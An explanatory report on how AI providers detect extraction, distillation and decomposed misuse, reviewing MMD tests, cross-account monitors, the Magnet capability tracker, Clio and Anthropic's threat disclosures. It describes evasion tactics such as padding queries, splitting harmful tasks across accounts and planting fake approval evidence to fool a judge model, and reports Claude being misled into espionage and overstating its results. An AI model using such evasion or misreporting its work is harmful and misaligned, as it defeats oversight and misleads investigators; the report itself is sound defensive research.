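A larger window can make up for dilution, but if the attacker halves the hostile share, the provider needs a window four times as large to detect the attack equally well. For example, 75 hostile queries in a window of 1,500 are about as visible as 150 in a window of 6,000. The number of queries an attacker can hide therefore grows with the square root of the traffic. Khilar also found a square-root law, for the capacity of the campaign that is hardest to detect.

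### Results on fourteen pairs of datasets

Liu and colleagues paired attack queries from four published extraction methods with harmless queries from public datasets, making fourteen pairs. The attack queries included medical questions, reading-comprehension questions inside a fixed template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The harmless ones included film reviews, news stories and real conversations about medicine. For each pair, they tested 50 harmless windows, 50 attack-only windows, and 50 windows at each of several mixtures of the two. They repeated the experiment three times.

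They also tested six other methods on the same windows. One averages the Mahalanobis distance over each window, which measures how far a query lies from the centre of harmless traffic, adjusted for the normal spread. Liu and colleagues also adapted PRADA, applying its nearest-neighbour distances to text embeddings and setting the thresholds from harmless text.

| Method | Harmless windows flagged | Recall, 5% hostile | Recall, 10% hostile | Recall, 25% hostile | Recall, 100% hostile |
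|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Adapted PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD's recall drops sharply between 10% and 5%, as expected from the e² rule. The Mahalanobis distance does better at 5%, but it probably raises too many false alarms to be practical. A provider with a million harmless requests a day would have to investigate about 95 false alarms daily with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with two with MMD. Even two alarms are a fair amount of work, since each covers 1,500 requests and the test does not identify which of them caused it.

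The averages also hide large differences between pairs of attack and harmless traffic. At a hostile share of 5%, MMD caught every window in which the attacker had put reading-comprehension questions inside a template. It caught only 4% when the attack used Wikipedia text and the harmless queries came from BoolQ or SQuAD, two sets of questions about Wikipedia passages. Even at a 10% share, recall was 51.3% for BoolQ and 60.7% for SQuAD, and at least 99% for the other twelve pairs. In the two hard cases, the attack and the harmless traffic covered similar subjects, so MMD²(attack, harmless) was small to begin with.

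The medical pair is closest to the traffic of a commercial chatbot because its harmless queries came from real users. On this pair, MMD caught all the attacks at 10%. At 5%, it caught 46.7% on average, but with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three runs.

The 0.3% false positive rate amounts to about six alarms in 2,100 harmless windows. Several of the pairs share a harmless dataset, so these windows provide less evidence than 2,100 independent windows would.

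The choice of embedding model also makes some difference. Across five models, recall at 5% ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%, while the false positive rate stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%.

### How large a window?

In a separate test on five of the pairs, Liu and colleagues varied the window size. With 1,500 queries, recall was 74.4% at a hostile share of 5% and 93.6% at 10%. With 100 queries, it fell to 1.2% and 4.8%. The smaller window makes the signal 15 times weaker relative to chance. By the formula above, about 19% of a 100-query window would have to be hostile for the attack to stand out as clearly as 5% does in a 1,500-query window. This roughly matches the experiments, where recall stayed close to 100% at every window size once at least a quarter of the queries were hostile.

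Lowering the threshold helps much less than enlarging the window. On the same five pairs, moving the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised recall at 5% from 74.4% to 83.6% and the false positive rate from zero to 1.6%.

A provider therefore has to decide whose requests to put in a window. It could test each account separately, but the accounts in the campaigns Anthropic reported averaged about 667 exchanges each, so a typical one would never fill a window of 1,500. Windows of 100 would still work against an account that only collects training data, because almost all of its queries would be hostile.

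But this plan could raise false alarms about harmless accounts. A law firm sends mostly legal questions and a tutoring app sends mostly homework, so both would look very different from the provider's traffic as a whole. The 0.3% false positive rate can't be used to predict how often they would trigger an alarm, because Liu and colleagues took their harmless windows at random from the same dataset as the baseline. Each window was therefore a fair sample of normal traffic, which a single customer's requests almost never are. Comparing each account with its own history would avoid this problem, except for new accounts, which have no history.

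The provider can instead pool many accounts in one window. Individual habits then tend to average out, but the attack is diluted too. If a campaign sends 16 million exchanges while the provider handles a billion, the attack makes up 1.6% of the traffic, and the squared MMD is about 1/3,900 of its undiluted value. To detect this campaign as reliably as a 5% attack in a window of 1,500 requests, the provider would need a window of nearly 15,000. That takes almost 100 times as many comparisons between queries, and at a gateway with little traffic, the alarm would also come later.

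### The cost of blending in

An attacker who knows about the test can add harmless-looking queries as padding. Juuti and colleagues estimated how much padding it would take to evade PRADA by simulating an attacker who knew both the method and the threshold. The attacker needed roughly three to ten padding queries for each useful one, depending on the attack and the model. One attack on the digit classifier used 1,600 queries and needed another 14,274 to avoid an alarm. These are minimum estimates, because Juuti and colleagues calculated the distances the padding would need without producing suitable images. When they tried to make such images by adding random noise, PRADA still detected the attack.

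Padding works against MMD by diluting hostile queries with harmless ones. To bring the hostile share of an account down to 5%, an attacker has to send and pay for 19 harmless queries for every hostile one. This makes a large campaign much more expensive, but only if the provider tests accounts separately. If it pools them, other customers' queries dilute the hostile ones at no expense to the attacker.

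An attacker can also choose useful queries that look more like normal traffic. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a copy of a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. One version of the attack penalised queries that raised the MMD score, and another picked queries close to the harmless ones.

| How the attacker chose queries | MMD recall at a 5% hostile share | Accuracy of the copied model |
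|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| Penalty for raising MMD | 70.0% | 67.4% |
| Closeness to harmless queries | 78.0% | 67.1% |

Guessing would be right about half the time on this task, so by hiding, the attacker lost about a third of the copy's advantage over guessing for a modest drop in detection. When the hostile share was 10% or more, MMD still detected every window. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one small task and two evasion methods. Liu and colleagues expect that a stronger attacker could do better by paraphrasing queries or choosing from a larger pool. Copying a film-review classifier is also very different from distilling a frontier model's abilities.

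Khilar found a similar trade-off. Padding every account with natural prompts defeated the first version of the monitor, but Khilar countered this. One group of campaigns escaped detection, but each kept at most 42% of the gain from a campaign that took its prompts from a dataset.

Tests of this kind cannot catch every attack, and Khilar calls query monitoring "a filter, not a wall". If the attacker's queries follow exactly the same distribution as harmless traffic, then μ_A equals μ_H and the squared MMD is zero, however large the window. However, an attacker who matches that distribution gives up all choice over what to ask. Khilar shows that the hardest campaign to detect is one in which the attacker sends the usual mix of prompts but slightly favours some of them. More generally, Gretton and colleagues note that no test on samples of a fixed size can guarantee to tell two distributions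 apart without some assumption about how they differ.

### Untested kinds of traffic

The MMD detector has so far been tested only against model extraction, in an offline experiment on public datasets. Liu and colleagues did not test it on long conversations, on requests from AI agents that use tools, or on a commercial provider's logs. Their method also assumes that the baseline contains no attacks, and in their tests it began to fail when attack queries made up 5% of the baseline.

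The test might be good at detecting repeated probing of a safeguard, since hundreds of variations on one prompt would raise the average similarity within a window. None of these studies measured this, and an attacker could weaken the signal by sending the variations slowly, among thousands of other requests.

The MMD test is much less suited to detecting distributed misuse. If someone splits a harmful task into a dozen requests, those requests make up 0.8% of a window of 1,500, and the squared MMD falls to about 1/15,600 of the value it would have if such requests filled the window. To find them, a provider would need evidence linking them, such as their timing or the payment details behind the accounts, but the MMD test uses only the text.

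## The case for connecting sessions and accounts

A provider can recognise a task divided among sessions or accounts only by putting its parts back together. Supporters of this approach want to judge misuse by the combined effect of related requests, whoever sent them. They build cross-account monitors, which store evidence from many sessions and accounts and analyse it together, much as Anthropic's investigators did by hand in a 2025 espionage case.

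A cross-account monitor has to find the few related requests among millions of others, then determine whether they are harmful in combination.

### One user's separate conversations

The easiest way to find related requests is to assume they come from the same account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) made this assumption in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* when they tested a monitor that reasons over a user's separate conversations.

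Researchers generated 50 dangerous biology questions that strong models usually refused and weak models got wrong. They then had a weak model break each question into innocent-looking ones, send these to a strong model, and combine the answers.

These smaller questions were hard to recognise one at a time. Llama Guard 3, Meta's request classifier, had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training it on a fifth of the test material raised this to 0.76. The same training gave 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards.

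Showing the classifier a user's latest 30 or so prompts worked only if many of them were harmful. A user can push harmful prompts out of this recent set by sending enough harmless ones in between. Brown and colleagues' monitor therefore scores how suspicious each prompt is and stores the 30 highest-scoring prompts from the user's whole history, instead of the most recent ones. Whenever a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the stored prompts and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

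This buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller Llama Guard, so the extra evidence does little to improve a weak judge.

Users can still dilute their harmful prompts with harmless ones. This table gives the share of alarms that were right when the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the attacks:

| Harmful share of the prompts | Right alarms, judging each prompt alone | Right alarms, judging the buffer |
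|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The buffer holds up well against dilution because harmless prompts seldom outrank harmful ones. Part of its lead may come from counting users instead of prompts, since harmful prompts are rarer than harmful users. But even with the buffer, more than four in five alarms were wrong, so a provider that blocked every flagged user would mostly block harmless ones. The paper's "false positive rate" equals 100% minus the share of correct alarms in every row, so it probably measures the share of alarms that were wrong, not the share of harmless users the monitor flagged.

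The monitor also loses track of anyone who changes accounts. Brown and colleagues reply that new accounts take money and effort, that switching between them can leave traces, and that providers could check identities more strictly. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns suggest that a well-funded attacker can afford the current cost.

### Why not read everything?

Some models can now read a million tokens or more at once, so a provider could give one the entire log. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), written for the security company Intrinsec AI, tests this idea by comparing three detectors. One judged each session separately, another read every message from every session in order, and a third read only the 50 fragments that a ranking method rated most important.

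Azarafrooz then rewrote attacks so that they were visible only across sessions. The detector that judged sessions separately lost about half its recall. So did the detector that read everything, even though the log fitted easily into the model's memory. Only the detector with 50 fragments kept its recall. Each test set had 54 scenarios and all the detectors used Claude models, so Azarafrooz claims only a broad pattern. That pattern agrees with the 2025 biology tests, where choosing the right prompts also mattered more than keeping the latest ones.

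Other monitors track a single conversation. In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues built a sequential monitor that rereads the conversation with each new message and assesses what the tasks would accomplish together. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a 2026 paper, proposes a more compact record of how far the conversation has drifted, what the model has disclosed and whether its refusals have softened.

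A monitor that sees the whole conversation may still fail to step in at the right time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 AI agent transcripts. Those that judged the agent's actions recognised divided tasks well, with an AUC of 0.95.

Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor raised its first alarm. They gave credit only if the alarm came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that completed the attack. In one transcript, this period ran from message 25 to message 68. An alarm at message 1 would have interrupted harmless work, and one at message 71 would have been too late. Every monitor did poorly on divided tasks by this standard.

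### Linking accounts by what they ask

An attacker with many accounts leaves no common user ID to search by, but the requests may still have subjects, tools or targets in common. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, used these similarities to link accounts while requests were still arriving. Their monitor handles each request as follows:

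1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores them from 0 to 1 for suspicion. This model is the standard monitor, which sees one conversation at a time.
2. An embedding model computes the embedding of the same text.
3. The monitor compares this embedding with the centre of each cluster, a group of similar earlier conversations. It adds the request to the nearest cluster and updates the centre. If no centre is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
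4. Each cluster keeps its suspicious conversations in order of score, without duplicates. The monitor adds up the highest scores.
5. If the total passes a threshold, a second language model reads the new request alongside the cluster's most suspicious conversations and decides whether to refuse it. This also happens when the new request has a high score of its own that falls short of outright refusal.

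Suppose the monitor refuses a request at a score of 0.9 and reviews a cluster when its four highest scores add up to at least 2. Four requests in a cluster, each from a different account, score 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. None comes near 0.9, but they total 2.1, so the second model reviews them. The real monitor also requires several earlier conversations to exceed a minimum score, so one high-scoring conversation can't trigger a cluster review by itself.

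The second model is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions software vulnerabilities or security exercises.

Adding up only a cluster's four highest scores avoids the dilution that weakens the MMD test, because a thousand harmless requests with low scores don't change the top four. But a busier cluster contains more harmless requests that happen to score high. If one harmless request in 1,000 scores above 0.45, a cluster of 1,000 requests will contain about one of them and a cluster of 10,000 about ten, which is enough to fill the top four without any attack.

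### Why comparing with cluster centres is cheaper

The monitor has to link each request before the user gets an answer. The cost depends on N, the number of earlier conversations, M, the number of clusters, and d, the length of each embedding. Brown and colleagues compare three ways to do it:

| Method | Work for each new request | Comparisons if N is 1 million and M is 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Group all conversations again from scratch | proportional to dN² | about 500 billion |
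| Compare with every earlier conversation | proportional to dN | 1 million |
| Compare with every cluster centre | proportional to dM | 5,000 |

The monitor also sorts the clusters by similarity, which adds work proportional to M log M. The saving lasts only while the number of clusters grows much more slowly than the traffic. A sudden variety of new uses would create many new clusters and reduce the saving.

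*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, another 2026 paper, proposes skipping clusters and retrieving related queries directly from a large bank of earlier ones before classifying a request. An approximate search index could be faster than comparing the request with every earlier query, but it might miss some matches.

The second language model takes far longer than the comparisons, but the monitor rarely calls it. In tests by Brown and colleagues, about 99% of traffic had negligible extra delay compared with the standard monitor. The rest had to wait for the second model.

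### Results in simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues had a weak model divide cybersecurity exercises among stronger agents in separate accounts and present each part as ordinary engineering work. They hid 50 of these campaigns among harmless conversations from public collections of coding and web-browsing tasks, and repeated the test with five samples of harmless traffic. The standard monitor used the same language model as the monitor being tested, GPT-4.1 mini, and the same instructions about what counts as harmful.

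| Harmless conversations per hostile one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

Linking accounts clearly helped, though the gap between 65.8% and 55% is only about five of the 50 campaigns. The standard monitor caught only 20% of distributed attacks in an earlier comparison. It did better here, probably because a campaign now counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. A single refusal may not stop the attacker, who can reword the request or send it from another account.

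The cross-account monitor also caught campaigns sooner. With 100 harmless conversations per hostile one, the paper's measure of harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4. At this setting the monitor caught 85% of campaigns and refused 4.3% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor would have had to refuse 9.01% of harmless conversations to catch as many campaigns.

The cross-account monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, most clearly at the 85% catch rate. With ten harmless conversations per hostile one, the monitor could catch 85% while refusing at most about 3.1% of harmless conversations. With ten times as much harmless traffic, that limit rose to 4.3%. The standard monitor judges each conversation separately, so its error rates shouldn't depend on the amount of other traffic.

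A commercial service would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every hostile one. If linking accounts keeps getting harder as traffic grows, its advantage could become small or disappear. A provider could slow this by sending only the riskier part of its traffic to the monitor. Brown and colleagues think the method works best when a provider can filter its traffic first.

### The red-team exercise

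Six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. Unlike a real attacker, they could see each request's suspicion score and cluster. They could also clear the monitor's memory and start again.

Brown and colleagues found that superficial changes in wording could scatter one campaign across neighbouring clusters. Evidence then built up more slowly in each cluster, which delayed a review. They changed the monitor to consult a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one.

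Ambiguous conversations also stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms. The repaired monitor removes duplicates, ranks the rest by how suspicious they are, and passes only the top few to the second model.

The second model adds a weakness because it reads text that attackers have written. Some of the testers planted false evidence in their conversations that earlier checks had approved them. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%) and missed 116, so a provider cannot rely only on instructions telling a model to distrust what it reads.

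Brown and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor offers some protection against repeated probing. People who try to jailbreak a model tend to reuse variations of the same prompt, even after switching accounts. The clusters grouped these variations, and the monitor refused harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More text in the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens.

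### Tracking capability instead of intent

Suspicion scores depend partly on how a person words a request, so a plausible excuse can lower them. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes ignoring what users say they want and recording what the model has given them. A working login page that collects passwords is equally useful to a criminal whether the request mentioned fraud or a website migration.

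Magnet needs experts to list the components of each kind of attack in advance. After each session, a language model reads only the AI system's outputs and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet combines the results for all of a user's sessions with a logical OR:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Here v₁ is the list of ones and zeros for the first session, and V is the user's inventory. Suppose an attack has five components. One session produces the first component (10000), the next produces none (00000), and a third produces the first again along with the fourth (10010). The inventory is then 10010, or two of the five components. Magnet raises an alarm when the share of any one attack's components in the inventory reaches a threshold the provider sets.

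A user cannot dilute the inventory, because harmless sessions add only zeros to it and repeated components don't change it. An investigator can also see which components led to the alarm, and a list of components is much easier to check than a single suspicion score.

In the attacks that Isak and Dressman built, splitting a harmful task across fresh sessions raised the average success rate across nine models from 18.7% to 37.4%. They then compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, about half of them attacks and the rest harmless conversations. One detector judged each session separately. Another, based on Azarafrooz's design, kept the 20 messages that most resembled known attack components and judged them together.

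| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 most relevant messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision in this table can be calculated from its recall and F1. Looking across sessions made a large difference, but counting capabilities added little. If half of the scenarios were attacks, the three extra points of recall mean about five more attacks detected.

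Isak and Dressman expected Magnet to be better at resisting attempts to bury the evidence. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors. They then copied the messages from one attack session up to 25 times, so that the copies would crowd other evidence out of the 20-message memory:

| Copies | Recall, 20 messages | Recall, Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
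| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The message detector held up until there were 20 copies, and beat Magnet at 15. Duplicates should not affect Magnet's recall, so its variation probably means that the language model does not always recognise the same components. A simple check for duplicates, like the one in the cluster monitor, might remove much of the message detector's weakness.

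Magnet also never removes components from a user's inventory. That helps against an attacker who works slowly, but a freelance web developer may produce the same components, such as login forms, email templates and hosting instructions, for honest work within a month. An account that serves a million users of one app would collect them much faster. The tests covered only phishing and one kind of improvised weapon. Magnet also linked sessions by user ID alone, so a second account would start with an empty inventory.

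A more serious problem for detecting new query patterns is that Magnet can find only attacks whose components an expert has already listed, which is why Isak and Dressman compare it to signature-based detection. Magnet can recognise a known attack in unfamiliar wording and in any order, but a new model may enable attacks that nobody has yet broken down into components. The cluster monitor needs no such list, although its judge still needs a policy defining what is harmful.

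### A narrow policy and tidy traffic

That policy was unusually simple in the tests by Brown and colleagues. It prohibited the exploitation tasks found in security competitions and allowed ordinary software engineering and defensive security work. They chose it so they could test realistic tasks safely, and they don't claim that providers should refuse security competition exercises.

The harmless traffic came largely from ordinary programming and web tasks, so a monitor could do fairly well by detecting that several accounts were working on security problems. On a real service, some of those accounts would belong to students practising for a competition or to a company testing its own systems. According to the second model's instructions, the policy can block legitimate defensive work. Including a realistic number of security professionals in the traffic would probably raise the false positive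 rate.

The results also do not show that the monitor would work for other kinds of misuse. The parts of a cyberattack often concern the same files or the same target, which helps the embedding model group them. The parts of a biology project might have much less in common. In the 2025 biology tests, the monitor could group the questions by account, so they did not need to resemble one another.

Both kinds of monitor also need stored text, so they cannot cover customers with zero-data-retention agreements or piece together a campaign spread across several cloud platforms.

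### When nothing links the accounts

A provider sometimes can't tell from traffic alone whether several accounts belong to the same person. Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces of information, each harmless by itself, and three new accounts request one piece each. The accounts may belong to one person who will combine the answers, or to three strangers. Either way, the provider sees the same requests from the same accounts at the same times. A monitor that relies on this traffic alone must therefore treat both cases alike, and it risks either completing an attack by allowing all three requests or turning away a harmless user by blocking one.

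Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved this argument mathematically in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Their proof assumes an ideal monitor with unlimited computing power, the full history of requests and exact knowledge of what each answer would contribute to a harmful task. Even this monitor could not identify who would combine the answers.

If the attacker gets only one attempt, the ideal monitor can still do well when harmless users ask for the same pieces of information through long-standing accounts, because it can treat requests from new accounts with more suspicion. If harmless requests also come from new accounts, any increase in security blocks more of those users. If attackers can keep trying and learn from each refusal, the monitor loses its advantage even when harmless users have long-standing accounts.

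Sun and colleagues built 91 harmful tasks that need 365 separate pieces of functionality, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They allowed a monitor to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten monitors they tested either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. On kinds of task the monitors had not seen, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt.

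These results seem to contradict the cluster monitor's success, possibly because the two tests used very different harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues drew theirs from general programming and web tasks, so an attack's parts could stand out by their subject. Sun and colleagues removed that clue by matching every part of an attack with harmless requests for the same thing. Real traffic probably falls between the two and varies by subject. Few customers may ask about an obscure piece of industrial equipment, while thousands ask how to compress a folder. The tests also had different false alarm limits. The cluster monitor refused at least 1.47% of harmless conversations in the results above, though conversations and single requests are not directly comparable.

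A better language model would not solve the problem Sun and colleagues describe, because the provider still wouldn't know who receives the answers. They argue that a provider needs evidence or controls from outside the requests, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how customers use the answers.

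## The case for analysing logs afterwards

When a request arrives, a gateway checks the key and perhaps the text, but it does not look through billing or sign-up records. Those records often show which accounts belong together, for example when several share a payment card or were opened within minutes of one another from the same network address. Another AI company may also have banned the same people a week earlier.

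Investigators working from stored logs can compare all of this with the requests, and can take days if necessary. Supporters of this approach think it is how providers catch coordinated campaigns in practice. They can cite real cases, while most of the evidence for statistical tests and cross-account monitors comes from simulated attacks.

### How separate records add up

A single match between two accounts proves little. Thousands of students share a university's network, and one company may pay for several accounts with the same card. Several matches together are much stronger evidence, and Bayes' rule shows by how much:

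odds after the evidence = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Each L is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a match is between two accounts with the same operator than between two unrelated accounts. Suppose the odds that two accounts have the same operator start at 1 to 100,000. If they do have the same operator, a shared network is 20 times more common, synchronised activity 50 times, and a shared payment card 2,000 times. The network and timing together raise the odds to 1 to 100, and adding the card raises them to 20 to 1. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much a record that the gateway doesn't have can help an investigator.

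Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the matches are independent, and they aren't when traffic comes through a reseller. A reseller's unrelated customers all reach the provider through the same accounts, cards and addresses, so the evidence identifies the reseller but not who wrote the prompts.

### Finding a place to start

Nobody can read millions of conversations, and a keyword search finds only what someone thought to look for. In December 2024, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described a way round this in *Clio* (2024). Clio uses language models to summarise and group conversations, so that an analyst can see what people are using Claude for without reading the conversations. It works in stages:

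1. A language model describes one aspect of each conversation, usually what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details.
2. Clio groups descriptions with similar meanings into clusters.
3. A language model summarises each cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or users.
4. Another check grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains direct identifiers such as names and 5 means that it contains only general details.
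5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones.

Analysing logs afterwards suits new query patterns because nobody has to describe the misuse in advance. If hundreds of accounts ask for the same narrow kind of data analysis, their requests should form a noticeable cluster.

However, the privacy protection makes small attacks harder to find. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on Clio's privacy, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size. A harmful task split into a dozen requests would fall below that minimum, and a single user's campaign would also be left out if Clio required several users per cluster. To ban anyone, investigators also have to trace a cluster back to its accounts, which gives up some of the privacy that the summaries provide. *CLIOPATRA* also presents an attack that extracts private information from the summaries themselves.

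Anthropic has since published a series of threat reports. One of them, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025), covered a large extortion operation, a North Korean employment fraud and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. The reports contain much more detail about what the attackers did than about how anyone found them, so it is hard to tell how many cases began with a cluster, a classifier's alarm or a tip from another company.

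### Three distillation campaigns

The three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 are the best-known result of this kind of work. The company attributed each one "with high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany a prompt) and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

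| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
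| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek's campaign made up less than 1% of the total, so volume alone would probably not have exposed it. The accounts stood out because they sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which an operator spreads work across accounts to get more done and attract less attention.

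Moonshot AI was harder to spot because it used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic explains how it identified the company but not what first drew its attention to the accounts. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Investigators could therefore follow the campaign from data collection to launch, and see it switch to a new Claude model within a day.

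### What outsiders can check

Most of this account relies on Anthropic's own statements. The company did not publish the metadata, addresses or account lists, so nobody outside it can repeat the attribution or check that all 16 million exchanges belonged to the campaigns. It also did not estimate how many campaigns it had missed or how many harmless accounts it had banned. Anthropic had a policy interest in the subject, since it already supported export controls on advanced chips and argued in the same announcement that distillation strengthened the case for them.

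Other American companies made similar complaints. OpenAI told US legislators that it had seen continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil its models, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026). Lawfare reported that Google had described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, and that a White House memo in April accused groups based mainly in China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. These claims make Anthropic's more plausible. But the companies compete with the accused laboratories, and the White House may have relied partly on what the companies told it.

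China's embassy called the memo's accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, which covers a later government advisory, quotes no reply from the accused companies.

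Western critics mostly objected to Anthropic, which had made the accusation. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, said "Anthropic is guilty of stealing training data at a massive scale". CyberScoop also noted that American AI companies face lawsuits over copyrighted training data and that distillation is common in the industry. These objections are relevant to whether Anthropic deserves sympathy, but they give no reason to think that the campaigns did not happen.

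### An espionage campaign in small pieces

Log analysis also helped uncover the extent of a different kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September of that year. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

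The attackers had built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and kept track of the whole attack itself. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests.

The activity looked very different in aggregate. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second, which is too fast for a person working by hand but well within Anthropic's current standard rate limit. Far more data went into Claude than came out as text, which suggested that the model was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations. Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

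Anthropic says the "sustained nature" of the attack triggered detection. That is too vague to prove that linking sessions exposes hidden attacks, though people sometimes cite the case as proof. The team then mapped the campaign over a ten-day investigation, banning further accounts as it identified them. The case is therefore better evidence that logs can reveal how far a campaign extends than that they can reveal its existence.

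The logs were also not fully reliable, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Investigators had to confirm reported break-ins in other ways to avoid counting too many.

This report also gives outsiders little to examine. It names no victims, includes no network addresses or samples of malicious code that other security teams could look for, and does not explain how Anthropic concluded that a state was responsible.

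### The government's indicators

In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a warning about distillation with advice on how to detect it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses the three laboratories from February, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

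The advisory gives the accusations official support, but some of its details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 a month later, too late to have contributed to the original R1, which came out early that year. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but then the advisory's dates would be wrong. The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure how much the wider Chinese AI industry relies on it.

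The indicators are useful whoever is behind the accounts. The table combines the advisory's indicators with descriptions from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* and Paganini's (2026) *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*. The last two columns are an assessment of how each indicator would work in practice.

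| Indicator | Can one provider compute it? | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock with no idle periods | Yes, from timestamps | An app with customers in many time zones |
| A new subscription that reaches maximum use at once | Yes, from sign-up and usage records | A developer who moves existing work from a competitor |
| One subscription used at the volume of a large business | Yes, from plan and usage records | A single user who runs many agents |
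| An unusual ratio of subscriptions to API use | Yes, if it can match both to one customer | A company with few staff and a popular product |
| One account used from many addresses and programs | Yes, from connection records | Colleagues who share an account |
| Sudden changes in identifying metadata | Yes, unless a reseller removes it | A software update or an office move |
| Coordinated behaviour across a pool of accounts | Only for accounts it can see | Students with the same assignment |
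| Traffic that moves to another provider after a block | No | A backup system that works as intended |

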